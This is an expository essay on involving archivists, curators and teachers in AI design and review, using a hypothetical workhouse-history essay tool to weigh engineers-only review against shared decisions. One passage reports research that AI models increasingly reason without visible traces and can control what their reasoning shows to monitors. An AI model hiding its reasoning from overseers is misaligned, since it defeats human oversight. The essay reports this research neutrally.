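# Participation of curators, archivists and educators in designing and reviewing AI systems

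## Who these professionals are and which decisions shape an AI system

In some projects, archivists, museum curators, librarians and teachers supply records and texts to train an AI model, advise on what the system is for, check its outputs, and sometimes have the power to stop it. In others, the engineers who build the system make all of these decisions themselves. People disagree about which arrangement produces better systems, and about whether the professionals have much influence when they do take part.

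*Domain professionals* are people trained in the field where an AI system operates or from which its data come. *Engineers-only review* means that only the technical staff who build a system check its goals, data and outputs and make decisions about it.

### What each profession judges

Archivists decide which records to keep, a judgement they call appraisal. Records cost money to look after for as long as they last, so most of what a modern society writes down has to be discarded. The Society of American Archivists (SAA) includes in appraisal an understanding of what makes a record authentic, reliable and useful. Archivists also document a record's provenance, which covers where it came from, who made and kept it, and in what context. In its *Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, last revised in August 2025, SAA concedes that archival practice is never neutral. It expects archivists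 to document their own interventions, so an archivist who discards half of a collection should record having done so.

Curators run collections of objects. They research what an object is and where it has been, decide whether the museum should acquire or lend it, and choose how to display it and what the label says. In its new code of ethics, the International Council of Museums (ICOM, 2026) requires museums to present accurate and well-founded information, and tells staff who use digital technologies to bear in mind how easily these spread false information. Archivists and curators are a small pool from which to draw reviewers. The United States had about 9,300 archivists and 15,100 curators in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Archivists, Curators, and Museum Workers*, and both jobs typically require a master's degree.

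Librarians also choose and organise material, but much of their skill is in working with library users. Their duties include helping people evaluate search results and teaching classes about information sources, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Teachers judge what a pupil understands and what would help next. England's *Teachers' Standards* (2011) set minimum requirements for qualified teachers, including knowledge of how pupils learn, accurate marking and regular feedback. England's *Initial teacher training and early career framework* (2024) specifies that pupils must be able to act on feedback, and that over time it should help them monitor their own learning.

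### Who builds a system and who puts it to use

Suppose a software company wants to sell schools a tool that comments on drafts of history essays. Thirteen-year-old pupils write about the workhouse that stood in their town in the 1840s, where destitute people worked in return for food and shelter. The tool also points them to documents in the county archive, such as admission registers, official reports and letters from inmates.

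The company pays for access to another firm's general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, and adapts it, because building a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This puts two organisations, the company and the school, between the people who trained the model and the teacher.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses a system under its own authority. The essay company is a *downstream provider* because it builds another firm's model into its own product, and the schools are deployers. A body that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider, so a museum that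 commissions a chatbot and launches it as its own is legally a provider, even if another firm wrote the code.

The developer builds an AI system and the deployer uses it. Professionals usually have more influence over the deployer, mostly because they work there. A history teacher can talk to the head of the school, who can decline to buy a system, but neither of them has an obvious way to reach the firm that trained the underlying model. Under the Act, the provider also specifies a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

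A large deployer can require vendors to document earlier stages of a system's development. The Library of Congress' *LC Labs AI Planning Framework* includes a form that vendors must complete under one of the library's contracts for digital experiments. They must record the data's curatorial provenance, how they transformed the data, and the model's expected and actual performance. A county's schools have much less buying power. The county archive's position differs from both because it holds documents that the company wants.

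### The stages, from purpose to monitoring

Accounts of how AI systems are made begin at different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts with data collection. The US Food and Drug Administration puts planning and design first, and *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, also places the ideal start of risk management there. The earlier start is better here because people decide what data are for before they collect them. The stages after deciding the purpose are data selection, training, instructions, testing, deployment and monitoring. In real projects, these stages overlap and teams return to earlier ones.

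**Purpose.** The company's engineer proposes that the tool should raise the mark on a pupil's second draft, because a computer can score that. Wanting a measurable goal is sensible, since the team needs to know whether a change helped. The teacher points out that the tool could raise that mark by writing better sentences for the pupil. She wants the pupil's next essay, written without the tool, to be better. The archivist adds a third aim, which is for pupils to learn to tie a claim to a document and to ask who wrote the document and why.

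**Data selection.** The company needs past essays with teachers' comments, from which the model will learn, and archive documents, which the tool will search each time a pupil submits a draft. Only the essays are training data under the AI Act, which defines the term as data used to fit a model's adjustable parameters, but someone has to select both. The engineer takes every page the archive has scanned and drops whatever the text-recognition software cannot read, which removes the inmates' handwritten letters and keeps the printed reports of the officials who ran the institution. The archivist would take fewer pages, have volunteers transcribe the letters, and keep each catalogue entry attached to its document. The teacher is more worried about the essays and would add weak and half-finished ones, because a model that has learned only from good essays has little basis for responding to a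 poor one.

Some gaps are already present in collections before engineers use them. *AI Training Resources for GLAM* (Darby, Coleman et al., 2022), a review by library and museum staff, gives the example of British collections on the history of India, which are likely to over-represent English and Hindi relative to India's other languages. Models built on these collections can reproduce this imbalance.

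**Training.** Nobody in this example can change most of the training, because the model's developer has finished *pre-training* by the time the essay company signs its contract. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The company can still do some *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of material, here the marked essays. It can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. Somebody must decide who judges and by what rule. The engineer would recruit raters online and ask which of two comments is more helpful, which quickly yields thousands of ratings. The teacher would rank a comment with a question for the pupil above one with the answer, but raters who have never taught may well do the opposite. The archivist would have raters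 reject any statement about the workhouse that no document supports, however well it reads.

**Instructions.** Next the company combines the model with the other parts of the product, such as the archive search and the screen the pupil sees, and writes the instructions that go to the model with every essay. An engineer might tell the model to be accurate, be brief and correct every error. The teacher deletes the last instruction, because a pupil who misspells "parliament" needs less help than one who believes that families lived together inside the workhouse. Under England's *Initial teacher training and early career framework*, new teachers learn to put misunderstandings ahead of careless mistakes when they mark. The archivist adds an instruction to name the document, its author and its date, and to state when the archive holds nothing on the point. Rewriting instructions costs next to nothing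 compared with retraining a model, so this may be the cheapest stage at which to let a non-engineer change something.

**Testing.** The engineer keeps several hundred marked essays out of training and measures how closely the tool's comments match the teachers'. The archivist would prefer to ask about a year for which the admission register is lost, to see whether the tool invents an entry. The teacher would prefer to watch whether pupils in a class can use the comments they get. A tool could pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so it matters a great deal which test the company requires it to pass before release. NIST recommends keeping the people who build a model separate from those who verify it, but a company could satisfy that with a second team of engineers, without involving archivists or teachers.

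At deployment, the question is who sees a comment first. The engineer would send it straight to the pupil, since a quick reply is much of what the school is paying for. The teacher wants to see it first and be able to delete it, although with thirty essays to a class she may end up approving comments she has barely read. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. The archivist has no strong view on the order, but wants a permanent label on every summary the tool writes so that nobody mistakes it for the document. ICOM similarly requires museums to mark their copies clearly and permanently as facsimiles.

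**Monitoring.** In the third month, the tool starts to confuse two workhouses with the same name. The engineer sees a handful of complaints among thousands of essays and thinks the fix can wait for the next scheduled update. The archivist wants the affected documents removed from the tool that afternoon. The teacher needs to correct comments that pupils have already read, and would like to switch the tool off for her class in the meantime. Whether she can depends on the *override protocol*, which sets out who may override or suspend a system, on what grounds, when, and what record they must keep. If the company has no such protocol, she can only email it to ask for the tool to be switched off.

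### Objectives, training data and overrides

Nearly all of these disagreements concern one of three decisions. The *objective* is what a system is built or trained to achieve. A team sets it first in the statement of purpose, then again in the raters' rule, the standing instructions and the release test, and these may not agree. Meeting minutes therefore overstate the influence of a teacher who helps write the statement of purpose but never sees the release test.

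*Training data* are the texts, images or records from which the model learns. Timing matters more for decisions about training data than for other decisions, because removing material after training generally means training the model again. In an *override*, a person reverses, corrects or blocks an AI output or action. Overrides range from deleting one comment to shutting the tool down across the county.

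A professional can take part in any of these decisions without having power over it. The forms of involvement below are listed from least to most binding on the developer.

| Form of involvement | In the essay tool | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid labelling or testing | Teachers rate comments for an hourly fee, by the company's rule | Pay them |
| Consultation | The archivist reads the plan and sends remarks | Nothing further |
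| Co-design | Teachers and the archivist work with engineers on purpose, instructions and screens | Work with them, though the last word usually stays with the company |
| Shared decision | A panel of engineers, teachers and archivists must agree before release | Win the panel's agreement |
| Veto | The archive can withdraw its documents, or a school can halt the tool | Stop |

Labelling, consultation and most co-design are *advisory participation*, meaning that the developer is free to ignore the input. A shared decision or a veto is *binding participation*, which rests on a right that the developer must respect, such as a contract term or control of the data. The amount of work professionals do is a poor guide to whether their participation is binding. A teacher may rate four thousand comments in a purely advisory role, while an archive whose staff attend no meetings can still bind the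 developer through a withdrawal clause in its licence.

Official guidance can blur the difference between taking part in a project and making decisions about it. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists who does what in an AI project, includes domain experts among the people who create a system's concept and objectives. A separate entry describes their contribution as "essential guidance", while it assigns management and legal authority to senior leaders and the board, and purchasing authority to the people who handle procurement. A company could follow that list and involve an archivist from the first day without letting the archivist decide anything.

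There are three main positions on who should make these decisions. Some people think engineers should keep making them, because they understand how the system works and can be held accountable for it. Others think curators, archivists and educators should share them, because whether a system works depends partly on knowledge of records, objects and learners that engineers seldom have. A third group argues that most participation either lets the developer ignore what participants say or consults the wrong people, such as teachers instead of pupils, or archivists instead of the families in the records.

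## The case for leaving design and review to engineers

Hardly anyone explicitly defends engineers-only review in print, although companies often work that way. The best published support for it comes from researchers who want more participation but explain why it is hard to arrange at the size and speed of commercial AI. Meta has also publicly defended a faster form of internal review. The remaining arguments, about technical testing, accountability and paid specialists, are mostly reconstructed from what companies do.

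### Faults that show up only in technical tests

Suppose the essay company takes the teacher's advice and adds two thousand weak, half-finished essays to its fine-tuning data. If teachers write shorter comments on unfinished work, the model could learn to write short comments on all essays, including good ones. Nobody would discover this by reading the new essays, because no single example is faulty. An engineer could discover it by training two versions of the model that differ only in that batch and comparing their comments on several hundred drafts. The effect might then disappear once the company adds human feedback, if raters prefer longer comments. On this view, people who cannot run such experiments cannot tell a good decision about data from a bad one.

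Recent work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, lends this some support. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow an overseer to catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The overseer is now commonly a second AI model, which reads the first one's actions and written reasoning and can block an action before it does harm. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. A history teacher would not notice either change, even after reading every comment the essay tool produced.

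That is good evidence that some review needs technical skill, but weaker evidence about essay tools, because the institute focused mainly on agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Taylor and colleagues also did not study who should decide what a system is for. In the short-comments example, the engineer's experiment shows that the comments shrank, but whether a short comment is worse for a thirteen-year-old is a question about teaching. The engineer would have missed the change if nobody had thought to measure length.

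Technical staff also struggle with their own tools. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues, a team from Microsoft Research and two American universities, reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of how companies practise "responsible AI", meaning work on fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. They found more than 120 papers reporting that even the people assigned to this work often lack the expertise for it. In one study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour. In another, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, so engineers at today's leading AI companies may do better, but the review gives little reason to assume that a technical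 team will choose the right tests if left alone. One survey in the review also found that the American public cares more about transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners do, which would affect what each group thought worth testing.

### More text than anyone can read

At 250 words a minute, a full-time reader gets through about 27 million words a year. Reading a trillion words, not an unusual amount for pre-training a general-purpose model, would take all 9,300 archivists in the United States about four years. A tool used across a county could also produce thousands of comments a week to review.

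Researchers sympathetic to participation have raised the same difficulty. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked whether meaningful participation is feasible when developers collect such large datasets, train and release models so quickly, and deploy them so widely. Some teams involve outsiders in one part of a system, such as the choice of a performance measure. Delgado and colleagues saw no clear way to extend those methods to decisions about large-scale data collection or the purpose of a pre-trained model.

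Neither engineers nor archivists can read a trillion words. Engineers write rules for what to keep, apply them to all the text, and measure the result. The argument that there is too much text for archivists to review is therefore about who can write and check these rules, and it is much weaker if archivists review the sources, the rules and a sample of what the rules discard. For example, an archivist could object, without reading every scanned page, that the software is dropping all the handwritten ones.

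Volume is only part of what people mean by scale, though. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, identified three ways in which commercial AI and participatory methods pull apart:

- Companies develop centrally, while participatory projects spread development across many places.
- Companies consult a public they can count and sample, while participatory projects work with groups that define themselves. For the workhouse documents, that could mean descendants of the inmates who come forward.
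- Companies value public input for what it adds to the product. Participatory projects hold that people should have a say whether or not the product improves.

Young and colleagues concluded that these tensions depend on circumstances and that money could ease them. Commercial AI grew because companies paid for its infrastructure, and participation would need infrastructure of its own. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes projects that have grown beyond a single locality and one in which researchers and journalists designed a language model under the journalists' control. This seems right, but it leaves open who would pay. A small company selling essay feedback has little reason to fund a network of archivists that its competitors could use for free.

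### Putting participation in layers

A different reply is to stop trying to involve everyone in the general-purpose model. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing attempts to give outsiders a say in such models, which it calls "foundation models". It grades each attempt by how much power the participants had, from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Nearly all fell into the two weakest grades, consultation and inclusion. One of the few that came close to collaboration was an exploratory project in which African artists assembled a dataset of their own work for developers to license.

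Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. A few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The models are also meant to work everywhere, so companies ask participants about abstractions. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who has to say whether "being respectful" matters more in a model than "conveying clear intentions". She could contribute far more on the risks of a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom. Moats (2024), in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, similarly questions the search for abstract principles that command consensus in OpenAI's programme for gathering public views on its models.

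Suresh and colleagues therefore propose three layers. The *foundation* is the general model. The *surface* is a tool used in a particular place, where the people affected can help decide what it does and whether to have it. The *subfloor*, between the two, is a shared body of data, tests and rules for one field, preferably controlled by a non-profit, union, local government or community group. In their medical example, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech-to-text model, and audit it for known risks. Each clinic can then decide whether it wants a transcription tool without repeating that work.

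For the essay tool, a subfloor might be a joint body of history teachers and county archives. It could hold a vetted collection of marked essays, a list of documents with their provenance, and a standard test for invented sources. Any company selling history feedback could use these, and each school would only have to decide its own questions, such as whether pupils see comments before the teacher does. Members of a subfloor can also bargain together. In another of the paper's examples, publishers and writers pool their copyright claims and license their work through a media union, because one writer has too little leverage to change how a developer collects data.

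The proposal addresses much of the scale argument, since specialists do the work once for a whole field. Suresh and colleagues also concede something to the engineers. They still want participation in the general model but do not expect it to be enough there, and an adapted model inherits the general one's limitations. Their case studies draw on current uses of AI and conversations with experts but are hypothetical, so it is unknown how well a subfloor would work in practice. A subfloor with a very broad remit could also become another central authority that local people cannot reach.

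### Releases that will not wait for a committee

Meta is an example of a company speeding up review. Fortune (2025) reported that people had conducted nearly all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. Under a plan described in internal documents, a product team would instead fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team must fix before launch. NPR (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, found that the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. A former employee objected that engineers are not privacy experts. Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions and keeps human experts for new or complex ones.

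The fullest defence came from Sherman, a Meta representative, who told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that AI was not making the risk decisions. Sherman said people had worked out which decisions they could write down in advance, and the system applied them so that nobody had to remember to.

Outside experts find it hard to keep up with release schedules. Participants in two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed described failed attempts to involve domain experts in testing models. The companies' own responsible-AI teams wanted the experts there, but the timetables did not match and the budget was too small. Physicians and pharmacists could seldom attend several sessions. A panel of teachers and archivists that had to meet before every update would probably either delay the update or approve it with little scrutiny.

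But Sherman's defence applies equally to rules that teachers write. The teacher could specify once that the tool must never hand a pupil a rewritten sentence, and the archivist could write fifty questions about the year with the missing register. Software could run both checks overnight on every release. So while speed is a decent argument against holding a meeting before each release, it is a weak one against letting professionals write the tests. The tests would not cover cases that nobody foresaw, but Meta also says it uses people for those.

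### One team to answer for the result

If an AI tool gives a class incorrect information, such as that families lived together in the workhouse, the school will want to know whom to contact. This is clear when only engineers built and approved the tool. When a panel of engineers, teachers and archivists approved it, each member can assume that someone else checked the claim.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found a small version of this problem. They developed a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case had two official overseers, and documenting their roles revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility.

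Their remedy was to define the roles better. They expect that good oversight will often involve several people, each with an explicit task: an operator watches individual outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how the operators and developers communicate. They also found that filling in the template properly took domain, technical and governance expertise. The framework and its worked examples show that divided oversight can be clearly defined, but they do not establish that it catches more errors.

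A single accountable team is rare in any case. The essay company's engineers did not train the underlying model, and the people who trained it never see the pupils' drafts. Deng and colleagues describe responsibility in modern AI development as spread across many teams and suppliers, none of whom can see all of the others' data or decisions. According to Suresh and colleagues, large technology firms have stressed that they are not liable for what individual users do with their products. The researchers also admit that their own layers would spread accountability further, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for a harm that starts in the general model and appears in a local tool. Excluding the archivist would not settle who is responsible in such cases.

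The accountability argument is strongest against giving professionals a nominal role. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers who carry responsibility without the power to prevent harm can become scapegoats. A teacher who must approve every comment but cannot get the tool changed would be in that position, and she would be better off if the company alone took the blame.

### Specialists for hire

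A company that lacks knowledge of archives or teaching can hire people who have it. It can pay teachers to rate comments, or hire an archivist for a fortnight to try to make the tool invent documents, and in both cases the company decides what to do with the results. In September 2023, OpenAI invited outside domain experts to join a network for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Suresh and colleagues rank red teaming somewhat above ordinary rating work, because testers may spend weeks with a model and discuss it with the developers, whereas a rater typically picks the better of two outputs.

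According to Deng and colleagues, companies bring in domain experts to identify and resolve problems that their own staff would find difficult. Clinicians and medical ethicists, for instance, help assess whether a healthcare AI system is safe and clinically relevant. But good experts are expensive and short of time, and every healthcare study in the review reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard to show experts internal data. Some of the experts also worried that the push for profit and a quick launch conflicted with patient care.

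Paid annotators, who label training data, have even less influence. Many have not been taught to spot safety or fairness problems. Those who do spot one have few ways to object to the labelling instructions, partly because they work for outside vendors on tight deadlines.

The argument that companies can hire specialists is the most practical of the five, but anyone who makes it concedes that engineers don't know enough by themselves and claims only that they should decide after taking advice. That is probably sufficient for many faults. If the archivist reports that the tool made up an admission register, the company will want to fix it for its own sake. It is harder to rely on the company when good advice is bad for sales. Schools may buy the tool because marks on second drafts go up, which is the goal the teacher argued against, and the company can pay her for her advice and ignore it.

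Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards for such disputes, modelled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues found that these boards are rare and often lack clear authority. No published study appears to have compared engineers-only review with mixed review of the same system. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Most relied on interviews, which are better for learning where people felt ignored than for measuring how much worse the product became as a result.

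## The case for giving archivists, curators and educators a share in decisions

People who want archivists, curators and teachers to share in decisions think a company that hires an archivist for a fortnight misses most of what these professions could contribute, because it gets answers only to the questions it thought to ask. These professions have long-established methods for problems where AI teams often improvise, such as deciding which records to keep and how to describe them. Their members also have duties to people who are not the company's customers, including the families described in records and the children who read an AI tool's comments.

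### Collecting with a purpose

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) places ways of gathering data on a scale from *laissez-faire* to *interventionist*. At the laissez-faire end, a team downloads whatever it can find on the web in bulk. At the interventionist end, an archive such as Hoover in California, which collects material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century, turns away material that does not fit. Community archives, which belong to the people they document, fall in between.

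They argued that no point on the scale suits every project, but they objected that teams working with text and images tended to default to the laissez-faire end because web data were cheap and easy to get. Such data carry over the inequalities of the society that produced them and omit whatever never reached the web. For example, Gestapo officers burned their own records at the end of the Second World War, and a collector who does not know that will not notice the gap.

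Archives start from a mission statement, a public commitment to document a particular subject or group. The Schlesinger Library at Harvard undertakes to document women's lives, so its staff must seek out material that nobody has offered them. At Hoover, a committee agrees on the mission and a policy on what to collect and where to look. Professional curators then appraise each batch, asking how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and how valuable it might be to later generations. Finally, staff go through the folders and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Archivists record these decisions and list what the collection contains.

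Jo and Gebru drew lessons for AI teams on five concerns, which could apply to the essay tool as follows.

| Concern | What archives do | What the essay company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Publish a mission statement and look for material that fits it | Commit to finding inmates' accounts as well as officials' |
| Consent | Let communities supply, label and restrict their own records | Invite descendants to add family papers and mark what pupils should not see |
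| Power | Share costs and holdings through consortia | Work with a group of county archives that pool their scans and staff |
| Transparency | Record what they accepted and rejected, and why | Log every batch of pages it dropped |
| Ethics and privacy | Employ full-time collectors who follow a professional code | Make a named member of staff answer to a professional body for what goes in |

Some of these practices have a mixed record. In the 1990s and 2000s, critics faulted library consortia for bureaucracy, delay and unequal power among members. A technology company may also refuse to put valuable data into a shared pool.

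Jo and Gebru also applied the method on paper to the training data for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The data consisted of about eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that gave the data's source, its research purpose and the near-absence of selection. They then drafted one for a companion dataset of American English from people who write little online, and listed ways to find such material, including community archives, oral-history interviews and collecting kits for rural areas. The exercise illustrates the method but does not test whether a model trained on the companion dataset would have been better. They conceded that full-time staff and documentation would be expensive for datasets of this size, and that selective collecting gives power to whoever selects.

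### What a letter loses outside its file

To archivists, provenance includes how documents relate to each other as well as where they came from. A library can shelve a book by subject because the book mostly makes sense alone. In archives, part of the evidence lies in the relationships between documents, according to The National Archives' *Basic Archival Principles for New Cataloguing projects*. Archivists protect this evidence with two rules. Under *respect des fonds*, they keep together everything that one person or organisation created or accumulated (a *fonds*) and never mix it with anyone else's records. Under *original order*, they keep the documents in each fonds as their creator arranged them. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *respect des fonds* traces the first rule to a French circular of 1841.

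A workhouse clerk might have kept a file about bread. The first item is an inmate's complaint that the bread is mouldy. The next is a note from the master of the workhouse, assuring the clerk that the bread is wholesome and plentiful. Four more complaints follow, with no replies, and then a bill from a new baker. Anyone who reads the file in order will suspect that the master was wrong and that somebody eventually acted on the complaints.

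When the company scans the file, its software cannot read the inmates' handwriting, so those pages are left out. The rest go into a dataset with millions of other pages in random order. A model trained on that dataset processes the master's sentence as a plain description of workhouse bread and the baker's bill as an ordinary bill. The surviving pages are unaltered, but nobody can tell from them that four complaints went unanswered, because no single letter recorded that.

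The order of records matters too. King's College, Cambridge's *Section 2*, a guide for people new to archives, describes letters that their owner had sorted by subject. Rearranging them by date would lose whatever the owner's grouping revealed. If the clerk had filed the complaints under discipline rather than food, a historian could learn something about how he saw the people who wrote them. AIM's *Successfully Managing Archives in Museums* (2024) advises museums that hold archives to distinguish a run of single objects from a set of correspondence, which loses research value if its parts are separated.

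Correspondence has long been part of AI training. *Outlier and collapse* (Zimmer, 2026) traces a link from today's general-purpose models back to 500,000 internal Enron emails, which a US regulator released after the energy company's prosecution and which became a standard training dataset. An email that reads "fine by me" is of little use without the one before it. The Enron emails stayed together as one company's correspondence, which can't be expected of pages scraped from across the web.

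A model doesn't need the clerk's filing system to learn grammar, and the essay tool's search function can keep each page attached to its catalogue entry whatever happened in training. The loss matters more when people ask the model itself historical questions, and by then it is too late to fix. In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo argues that training permanently ends an archive's ability to govern how a developer uses its collections, unless the archive has first secured contractual protection. If Lo is right, an archivist who joins the project at the testing stage is too late for the most important decision, which is the terms on which the collections are used.

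### Filters as value judgements

*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats the datasets as informal archives. People assemble, name and cite them, and reuse them for purposes their makers never had in mind. Academic researchers built BookCorpus, a collection of books, for a model that judged how similar sentences were. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and other developers followed. Critics then objected to its contents and its probable breaches of copyright. The original researchers no longer distribute it, but copies still circulate.

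Supporters of giving archivists, curators and educators a share in decisions base their main argument on filtering, which they regard as a form of appraisal. A dataset builder wants well-written text without abuse or private information, but a computer cannot measure these qualities directly, so the builder chooses substitutes: resemblance to Wikipedia might stand for good writing, a list of banned words for abuse, and phone numbers for private information. Each choice involves an assumption about whose writing is good, what offends whom, or what counts as an invasion of privacy. Quality filters have removed text by people from poorer and more rural areas, although nobody set out to exclude them.

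To protect privacy, developers commonly delete contact details from training data. They also delete repeated passages, because a model is more likely to reproduce text it has seen many times. Both steps treat privacy as stopping the model from leaking particular details. A children's home report from 1958 might pass such a filter because it contains no phone number and only one child's first name, yet that child could still be alive and former neighbours could recognise the family. Desai and colleagues point to archival and information scholars who say collectors should consider what the people in the data would want and discuss hard cases with a review board.

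Desai and colleagues argue by analogy and from other researchers' findings, and they did not test whether archivists would filter better. They do establish that a filter contains somebody's values, which undermines the claim that filtering is purely technical but does not show that the values should be an archivist's. An engineer who keeps whatever raises the model's test scores also makes a value judgement, and the company may be happy to defend it. For very large datasets, Desai and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers work out the criteria for quality or abuse with outside participants and then build them into an automatic filter.

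### Records with many makers

Cambridge University Press' *AI and Archives*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, cautiously identifies an "archival turn" in AI research, in which researchers borrow ideas such as provenance and appraisal. Archivists themselves are harder to find in the field. Rodriguez and Thierstein, in *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*, want archivists to join discussions about AI data but expect difficulty, because the industry looks to computer scientists, mathematicians and designers. Thylstrup, in *The Allure of the Model*, argues that even critical scholars of AI underuse archival theory.

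Archivists who joined would probably object to what AI teams now mean by provenance, which is often tracing a text to one source and one rights holder to establish that it is authentic and that the developer may use it. Archivists spent much of the past half-century moving away from the idea that a well-documented record is a neutral one. The state archives of apartheid South Africa, for example, contain only what officials chose to write down and did not destroy, and what archivists decided to keep, so even fully documenting every surviving file would not make the archives a fair picture of the country.

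Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that no dataset can be representative, and that developers should describe the perspective their data contain instead of trying to build one that is. They would also like AI to use the "null value", a database term for an entry deliberately left blank. Historians of slavery have used the idea to hold a place for people whose stories nobody can recover. The essay tool could include an entry for every inmate in the admission register, even those who left no letters. A pupil might then learn that four hundred people entered the workhouse in 1847 and that the words of three of them survive.

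Records also have more makers than a licence check would find. Johann Steinbruck, a fur trader in North America, kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A dataset would probably list him as the author, or perhaps his employer, the North West Company. But writing on birchbark was an Indigenous practice, and Steinbruck was married to an Indigenous woman. A family later looked after the journal, and editors and translators turned it into a book in 1999. All these people affected what a reader now finds. Similarly, the teachers who rate the essay tool's comments are among the makers of its training data, although their names appear nowhere.

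Some archivists hold that they have responsibilities to the people a record describes, its future users and the wider community, as well as to its creator. Copyright covers few of these people. For example, the inmates listed in a workhouse admission register did not write it and own no rights in it. A developer who asked only about copyright would look for the register's rights holder and would not consider what the inmates' descendants might think.

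Maemura's *Archives as Data and Data as Archives* takes the properties that have set archives apart from other resources, including the way their contents depend on one another, and applies them to training datasets. It also reports on workshops where archives practitioners and researchers hesitated to trust AI with the messy ways archives organise knowledge, and worried that computational methods marginalise the people in the records.

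### What curators owe to communities of origin

A curator selects and interprets objects, and both steps can go wrong in a dataset. A photograph of a carved mask might enter an image collection with the caption "mask, wood, 19th century". The caption is accurate, but a curator would want to add who made the mask, what ceremony it belonged to and how it left the community. The curator might also ask whether outsiders should see it. If the people it came from regard it as sacred, a museum may keep it in storage or return it, but a dataset that contains the photograph still lets outsiders see the mask.

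Mukurtu, a system that Jo and Gebru discuss, lets Indigenous communities make such choices themselves. Members upload their own material, describe it in their own vocabulary, flag what is sensitive and specify who may see or circulate it. One image, a 1993 photograph of a traditional Catawba dance, has labels written by local people. Someone who downloads a picture from the open web usually gets none of this information and may not realise that the picture was ever restricted.

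Klein and colleagues want developers to ask whose knowledge their data represent, whether they have authority to use it, and whether harm could result. They also acknowledge that if a culture is left out of the data, researchers cannot use the model to learn about it. Curators are used to weighing these considerations for one object at a time. It is less clear that this experience carries over to a million images, when the museum may know almost nothing about each one beyond its caption.

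Darby and colleagues argue that curators and archivists have an obligation to act as stewards of training data, from its creation to its reuse. Northeastern University's *Data Ark* describes a project that brings art history and museum studies to the documentation of training datasets. But museums have not always applied their own standards online. Famularo and Denton observe in *Memory Institutions Meet AI* that galleries, libraries, archives and museums have treated opening their collections as data as inherently good. A curator who would never lend a sacred object without consulting its community may work for a museum that has already put a photograph of it online for anyone to download. The duty to communities of origin also seems to support giving those communities a vote at least as much as it supports giving curators one.

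### When a correct answer is bad teaching

Teachers, who have no collection to protect, base their argument on what happens to the pupil. A boy writes in his draft that the workhouse "was built to help the poor". An AI tool replies that reformers in the 1830s wanted life inside to be worse than the poorest labourer's life outside, so that only desperate people would apply. The reply is correct and would pass any test of accuracy.

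The teacher might still delete the tool's comment. She can see that the boy took his sentence from a report by the officials who ran the place, and she would have asked him who wrote it and for whom. Working that out himself would help him do the same with the next document, whereas if the tool tells him, he learns one fact and will probably trust the next official report just as readily. Another pupil with the same sentence, who has already tried twice and is about to give up, might need to be told. The teacher may also know that a girl in the class lives in foster care, and would hesitate to send her a brisk paragraph about officials separating children from their parents.

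None of this appears in the essay, so a system given only the essay cannot take it into account. More data about each pupil would help with some of it, but would considerably reduce pupils' privacy. A better model may also learn to ask questions instead of giving answers. But somebody still has to decide how much struggle is good for a thirteen-year-old, and no fact about workhouses settles that.

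The other half of the argument is that people who have to answer for a result should have some control over what produces it. England's *Teachers' Standards* make teachers accountable for their pupils' attainment and progress, and when a pupil falls behind, the parents come to see the teacher. The company that supplies an AI tool answers to the school for a product that works as described, and it could meet every term of its contract while pupils got worse at writing without the tool. A teacher who is blamed for a tool she cannot change is in the scapegoat's position that Gaube and colleagues warned of.

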